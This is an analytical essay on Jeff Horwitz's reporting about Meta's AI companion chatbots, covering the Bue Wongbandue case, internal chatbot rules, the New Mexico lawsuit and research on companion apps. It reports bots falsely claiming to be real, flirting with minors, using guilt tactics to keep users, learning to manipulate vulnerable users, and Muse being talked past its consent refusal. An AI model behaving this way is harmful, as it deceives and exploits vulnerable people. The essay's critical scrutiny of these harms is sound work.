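Horwitz also sees the old habit of launching whatever raised the metrics repeated with AI companions. In the past, he said, Meta "wouldn't look too deeply under the hood," and with companions there was even less evidence to examine. Scientists who study one-sided and digital relationships readily told him that they lacked the data to say how bots would affect people's human relationships or their sense of reality. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who studies how children relate to technology at the University of Michigan, told The Wall Street Journal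 that finding out would require a pause, and added, "Tell me what mega company is going to do that work."

Horwitz sympathizes with the reshare button's creators, but the people who loosened the chatbots' restrictions deserve less sympathy, because Meta's own staff had predicted the specific problem with children, even though nobody knew the long-term effects.

Horwitz said that anyone at Meta who kept asking about downstream harms would have been showing "kind of a loser mentality." He was partly conceding that caution would have lost Facebook its early lead, and he called the complaint about Meta's focus on short-term growth "somewhat simplistic." He thought the problem extended beyond Meta. The whole field felt to him like a gold rush, and he didn't expect carefully designed products "at a time when every incentive is to gun the engines."

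If every company faces these incentives, however, they may be enough to explain why Meta built its chatbots, without reference to its history with the feed. But they don't explain why Meta went further than companies of similar size. The best evidence that it did is Horwitz's own reporting from April 2025, which describes Meta as the only leading AI company whose personas offered romantic role-play. Meta had also begun with a tamer chatbot than its rivals and changed course after its chief executive complained.

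Horwitz has less evidence about engagement for companions than he had for the feed. For the feed, he had the point values for likes and comments, test results, and a memo recording Zuckerberg's condition for a launch. For companions, he has employees' accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted and their view that the chatbot rules reflected an emphasis on engagement. He doesn't report how much less people would have used a bot that didn't flirt.

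### What he thinks is new

Hendrix asked Horwitz how the chatbots compared with the harms he had covered before, and suggested that they were an escalation because Meta was now producing the speech itself instead of giving predators and scammers somewhere to operate. Horwitz hardly mentioned the earlier harms in his answer. He said the question "gets to the nature of generative AI" and to how its rules will have to differ from those for social media. He gave this interview and the one to 7am in the same month, so he hadn't changed his mind between them. Jones had asked him about the company, whereas Hendrix asked about the harms.

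Horwitz argued that Meta was responsible for amplifying posts that other people wrote. A chatbot's messages have no other author, so, he said, the company can no longer defend itself by saying "We're just a platform." It is also hard for the company to call the output a mistake when its own policy, safety, legal and ethics staff have written guidelines that approve it.

The distinction is a little less clear than this suggests, because for most of the companions on Meta's platforms, a user picks the name and personality and Meta's model writes the conversation. Meta could reasonably say that it shares responsibility for a bot someone else designed to be seductive, but it can't say that about Billie, its own bot.

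Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from the platform producing it. In the story, which The Pulitzer Prizes reprint, she said the law has no settled answer yet, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question."

Horwitz noticed that Meta's rules for its AI were stricter than its rules for users in some cases and looser in others. He was fairly sure that a user could post sexualised fan art of Taylor Swift that the standards forbade Meta AI to draw. But he was confident that Meta would not allow a person to have the kind of romantic conversation with a child that the standards permitted a bot to have. He thought it an open question whether a chat with a bot is a private matter or whether the company has additional responsibility for what its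 systems produce. Neither answer seems to justify a looser rule for bots that talk to children.

Putting the bots in people's inboxes is also new. Billie's messages were at the top of Bue's inbox, above chats with his family and his friends in Thailand. Her picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, and the letters "AI" appeared under her name in smaller type. Lee said Meta has conditioned people to treat direct messages as personal, which makes a bot there seem more human.

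People readily see a mind where there isn't one. Horwitz often points out that someone built a successful business by sticking googly eyes on rocks and selling them as pets. He told Hendrix that even researchers who study AI companions slip into calling a bot "he" or "she." Bue's illness made him unusually vulnerable, but on this view he had an extreme form of a tendency that nearly everyone has.

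This kind of deception was already common on Facebook. When Bue started packing, Linda first thought a scammer was luring him to the city to rob him, but a Meta chatbot had invited him.

### What he would change

Horwitz told 7am that he was "not in any way hostile" to AI companions. Asked how to reduce the harm, he relayed experts' advice that bots shouldn't claim to be real people when a user seems confused, shouldn't suggest meeting in real life, and should at some point limit the fantasy.

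He gave Hendrix a stricter version of the first of these, saying that the default answer to "Are you real?" should perhaps be "Absolutely not. I'm a bot." Someone enjoying a role-play may ask the question as part of the game, and a bot that has to judge whether the person is really confused will sometimes be wrong. A bot that always answers no would spoil some people's fantasies, but it wouldn't have to make that judgment. Either rule would have covered Bue, who had told the bot that he was confused and had asked the question several times.

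Several states already require some disclosure. New York's law, for example, requires companions to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they aren't human. Bue's chat began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. His daughter, Julie, thought that he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him in New York if the bot had not answered that it was real. If she is right, an honest answer when he asked would have helped him more than the notice did.

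Horwitz also questions why Meta put companions into a social network. He said it is one thing to download an app, build an AI girlfriend and pay a subscription, and another to have "these not real people" distort the already shaky reality of social media. Keeping companions off social networks would protect people who, like Bue, may never have gone looking for one, but it would do less for those who choose one and become too attached. Character.AI, for example, is a separate service, and a Florida mother sued it after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that one of its chatbots had caused it.

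Beyond this, he is unsure what the rules should be. He told Hendrix that companies will probably launch more products and people will form more relationships with them before society decides which kinds are healthy and which are "bordering on unconscionable."

In August 2025, Horwitz said that coding assistants were clearly useful but couldn't justify all the money going into AI, so companies were pushing ahead in search of another profitable product. He thought companion bots were very good at banter and better at texting than most people, but he still didn't know how they would "make a ton of money." Zuckerberg has publicly argued for them by saying that most people have fewer friends than they would like. If Horwitz is right about the money, Meta took these risks before it knew how much it could earn, and its fear of missing another Snapchat or TikTok explains its hurry better than any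 profit from the chats.

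## What Meta disputes and what the evidence shows

When Meta objects to Horwitz's reporting, it usually argues that he chose documents selectively, and rarely that they are fake. Most of the dispute is therefore about what real documents and chats prove.

### Did growth drive the decisions?

Meta says the passages on children in the Content Risk Standards were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said those policies already banned sexualised role-play between adults and minors. Legal, policy and engineering staff all approved the document, which makes it less plausible that the contradiction went unnoticed, though a document of more than 200 pages could easily contain one.

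Horwitz replied that trainers were using the document anyway. This helps explain how the bots behaved but not why Meta had the rule, because trainers would follow it whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Drafts of the passage, with comments from the people who approved it, might show which it was.

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. On January 26, 2026, a filing in the case made public further evidence, a set of internal emails and messages about the chatbots. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reprints Horwitz's Reuters story about them.

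In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to sell adults romantic AIs that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block them. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had pushed back, "stating Mark decision."

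Stone replied on X that the story contradicted its own headline, because one of the messages reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually "explicit" conversations with young people, as Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026) recounts. Stone has a point, and by the same account Zuckerberg also wanted to stop adults from using underage bots for romance. But where Stone wrote "young people," Horwitz had written "at least younger teens," which leaves it unclear what Zuckerberg wanted for 16- and 17-year-olds. A ban on explicit talk would also still allow romance. Among the curbs that Zuckerberg supposedly blocked, the filing's evidence is clearest for parental controls.

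John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, passed on a better objection from a friend with long experience at a large company. A middle manager who says the chief executive decided something may be using his name to win an argument. Horwitz's story acknowledged that Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents it cited. Sources for Horwitz's earlier reporting at the Journal had described similar resistance from Zuckerberg, which makes the account more believable, but they may have been some of the same people. Gruber still held the company responsible for releasing the bots to teenagers, whoever made the decision.

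Even if every message is accurate, the filing contains little evidence about growth. According to the February summary, Zuckerberg wanted the "narrative" framed around "general principles of choice and non-censorship." The word "narrative" suggests that someone was thinking about presentation, but Zuckerberg could also have believed in the principles. His own messages, or his sworn testimony about what he decided and which usage forecasts he had seen, would be much better evidence than an employee's summary.

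In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people's mental health.

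His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), strongly supports Horwitz's claims about social media. Biedscheid found that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement," including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety. He relied partly on Meta's own research. Witnesses described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like." In 2019 Meta staff found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers," adults who cultivate children for abuse. But Biedscheid made no finding about what Zuckerberg decided about chatbots or why.

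Meta told Fortune (2026) that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal. Some critics object to the law behind the case rather than its facts. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, argues that states shouldn't use public nuisance laws to make judges redesign services that carry speech. An appeal could succeed on that ground without making the internal research any less damaging.

### The scam-advertising documents

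Horwitz's reporting on fraudulent advertising helps check his argument because Meta staff wrote down how much revenue they were prepared to lose. In a November 2025 story that The Pulitzer Prizes reprint, he reported that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue. That came to about $135 million of the $90 billion Meta took in during the first half of 2025. Meta estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was less than 4 percent of what those ads earned.

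The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." These limited how much revenue Meta could lose when staff tried to stop fraud, and the $135 million limit also included revenue lost from honest ads that they blocked by mistake.

Stone says the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some of Meta's other plans support him. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives decided to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from an estimated 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. That cut would cost almost 19 times the supposed limit if nothing replaced the lost ads, though other advertisers would buy many of the empty slots. If the team had abandoned a measure because it would have cost more than the limit, that would show the limit was real, but Horwitz doesn't report such a case.

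Meta did accept some lost revenue. It began charging suspected scammers more to win ad auctions, and Stone says tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He also says user reports of scam ads fell by 58 percent in 18 months. He says the 10.1 percent estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure.

Horwitz's December 2025 story with Tham about China is harder for Meta to explain. Meta calculated that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Then, according to an internal document, Meta asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck." Meta disbanded the team and let in new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16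 percent.

Stone says the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Reuters couldn't find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said, so his part in the decision is again uncertain. But Meta had a method that worked, stopped using it and then watched the problem return. Horwitz and Tham also report that the company wanted to limit the "revenue impact" of a crackdown. This is more direct evidence of a financial motive than anything Horwitz has on chatbots. But that revenue comes from advertisers, and Meta can earn it without getting anyone to spend more time on Facebook.

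### Was the chatbot behaviour typical?

For its April 2025 story, the Journal had hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months. Horwitz reported that the bots took part in sexual role-play with accounts of all ages, and that some posed as sexualised underage characters. Meta called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" and complained about people who spend hours manipulating its products into extreme uses.

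One reply in a test like this is enough to prove that the safeguards can fail, but more replies wouldn't show how often they fail for ordinary users, because the testers chose what to ask and when to stop. Measuring that would require a random sample of real conversations, and only Meta has them.

Meta said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02 percent of the replies that users under 18 received from Meta AI and from the bots people make with its tools, or one reply in 5,000. If every teenager used the bots the same way, one who got 50 replies a day would see sexual content about once every 100 days.

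Sexual replies are almost certainly spread unevenly across users. The 0.02 percent is an average that includes conversations about homework and holiday plans, and a small number of teenagers in romantic role-plays could be getting most of the sexual replies. Horwitz sees the same weakness in prevalence. The number also depends on what Meta counts as sexual, and a bot can tell a 13-year-old that it loves her without writing anything explicit.

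Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness on making social media less harmful, testified in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court that Meta's published prevalence reports measure the company's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems." Biedscheid agreed that the reports don't adequately inform the public of the risks to young users. The reports cover posts rather than chatbots, but a count of chatbots' sexual replies has the same problem if Meta's software misses some of them.

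Meta's complaint about manufactured scenarios is strongest for the most graphic chats, which testers steered towards sex, and much weaker for flirting. Wongbandue never asked for flirting, Reuters' later tests found more of it, and the Content Risk Standards allowed it. Flirting was therefore probably ordinary behaviour for these bots, but nobody outside Meta knows how common explicit chats with minors were.

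In an internal email that DZRH News quotes, Clegg worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked. Clegg had publicly defended the feed as a product of users' choices, so he didn't readily blame Meta for what people did with its products. But his worry was a prediction, and the email contains no usage figures.

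Biedscheid thought Meta should have expected the misuse even if it was unusual. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they didn't use chatbots as instructed. His reasoning is a sensible basis for requiring safeguards, but parents can't use it to judge how likely their child is to encounter the problem.

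Independent researchers could find out by drawing a random sample of chats, separating minors' chats from adults', and having people outside Meta label the replies. The judge ordered Meta to keep its Content Library open, with university boards deciding which researchers qualify. But that library contains public posts, not private conversations with bots.

### Does the lesson from feeds carry over?

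Meta's companion chats had no ads when Horwitz gave his August 2025 interviews, which left a gap in his comparison with the feed. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they saw elsewhere on its platforms. A long conversation can now make Meta money even if no ad appears in it, because someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots in their feed.

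This gives Meta a reason to want people to talk to its bots, but not necessarily to want the bots to flirt. A question about boots is probably worth more to an advertiser than an hour of flirting. Meta also said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health and sexual orientation, to target ads. The announcement therefore supports Horwitz's account of the general incentive more than his claim that romance serves it especially well, which depends on romance bringing people back.

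Meta's feeds and companions also work differently. The feeds keep getting better at whatever goal their developers set, as Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified in New Mexico. Horwitz's evidence on companions is about people choosing what the bots may say. He hasn't shown that Meta trained its companions on time spent or return visits.

If a company did train a bot on users' approval, the results could be worse than a badly tuned feed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Some bots learned to manipulate them, for example by encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the bots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards nearly everyone else.

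A safety test that averaged over all users could easily miss this. The result is frightening for anyone worried about people like Wongbandue, but the users in the experiment were other language models playing roles, and it doesn't show that any company trains its companions this way. Billie flirted with Wongbandue from the start, so his case can be explained without a bot that had learned to pick out vulnerable people.

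Companion apps seem to keep people engaged in ways they don't enjoy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In about two out of five, the bot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

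That is very close to the distinction Horwitz draws between using a product and being better off for it. But Meta's bots weren't among the six apps, and one of those apps, built for wellbeing, used no such tactics. The experiments also measured what happened just after a goodbye. The manipulation made some people want to stop using the app, so a company that uses it might lose users in the long run.

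The evidence on longer-term harm is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

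That is consistent with Horwitz's concern, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may simply talk to it more. Fang and colleagues did assign the conversation topics at random. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence compared with open-ended ones. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, and ChatGPT wasn't playing a romantic partner.

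Meta could test Horwitz's claim much more directly by giving a random half of willing adults a companion that is friendly but never flirts, then comparing how often the two groups come back and how they are doing several months later. If the flirting bot brought people back more often but left them no better off, the parallel with the feed would be very strong.

The law may treat the two products differently. Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's ranking algorithms, partly because this would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He raised neither obstacle when he banned romantic chats between Meta's bots and minors. He didn't explain the difference, but it fits Horwitz and Douek's view that a company is more directly responsible for its own chatbot's words than for a user's post.

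### What Meta has changed

Meta has become much stricter with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended their access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls, the safeguard that staff said Zuckerberg had rejected in 2024. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters* reports that the suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birthday and those Meta's software classified as belonging to teenagers. Teenagers could still use the general Meta AI assistant, with protections for their age.

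Meta announced the suspension days before the New Mexico filing became public and shortly before the trial. Biedscheid credited the company with significantly improving its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit. The improvements may well work, but the timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to them.

His order goes further, requiring Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using the bots to simulate such interactions with minors. But the order sets no deadline for introducing the new safeguards, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), and the five-year compliance period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The order also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18, and Biedscheid called the age checks he could order "far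 from ideal or sufficient."

Meta now openly permits sexual conversation for adults. Its AI agent, Muse, has a minimum age of 18, and a WIRED reporter got it to write explicit messages in October 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026), a Meta spokesman answered that adults can choose such conversations and that the company doesn't block what it regards as lawful adult behaviour. Meta can hardly describe this as a manufactured use of the product. The policy is also much easier to defend than letting bots romance children, because an adult who asks for a sexual chat has chosen it, which Wongbandue never did.

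It is less convincing when the chat involves someone else. Muse sexted as real people and also produced images resembling real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026). In her November report for 404 Media, Cole describes a test by Vanniall, an adult performer, who posed as a fan wanting to practise meeting her at a convention. Muse refused to infer Vanniall's consent from her professional work or to play a version of her who never said no, but it offered an identical "fictional" version.

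After light prompting, Muse went ahead anyway. Its version of Vanniall agreed to every advance in an explicit scene at a convention, the kind of place where a drunk fan had recently grabbed the real Vanniall. One performer ran this test with some help from others, so it has the same limits as the Journal's. But Muse's first refusals were about Vanniall's consent, which was the right concern, so Meta seems to have anticipated the problem, but its safeguard didn't hold.
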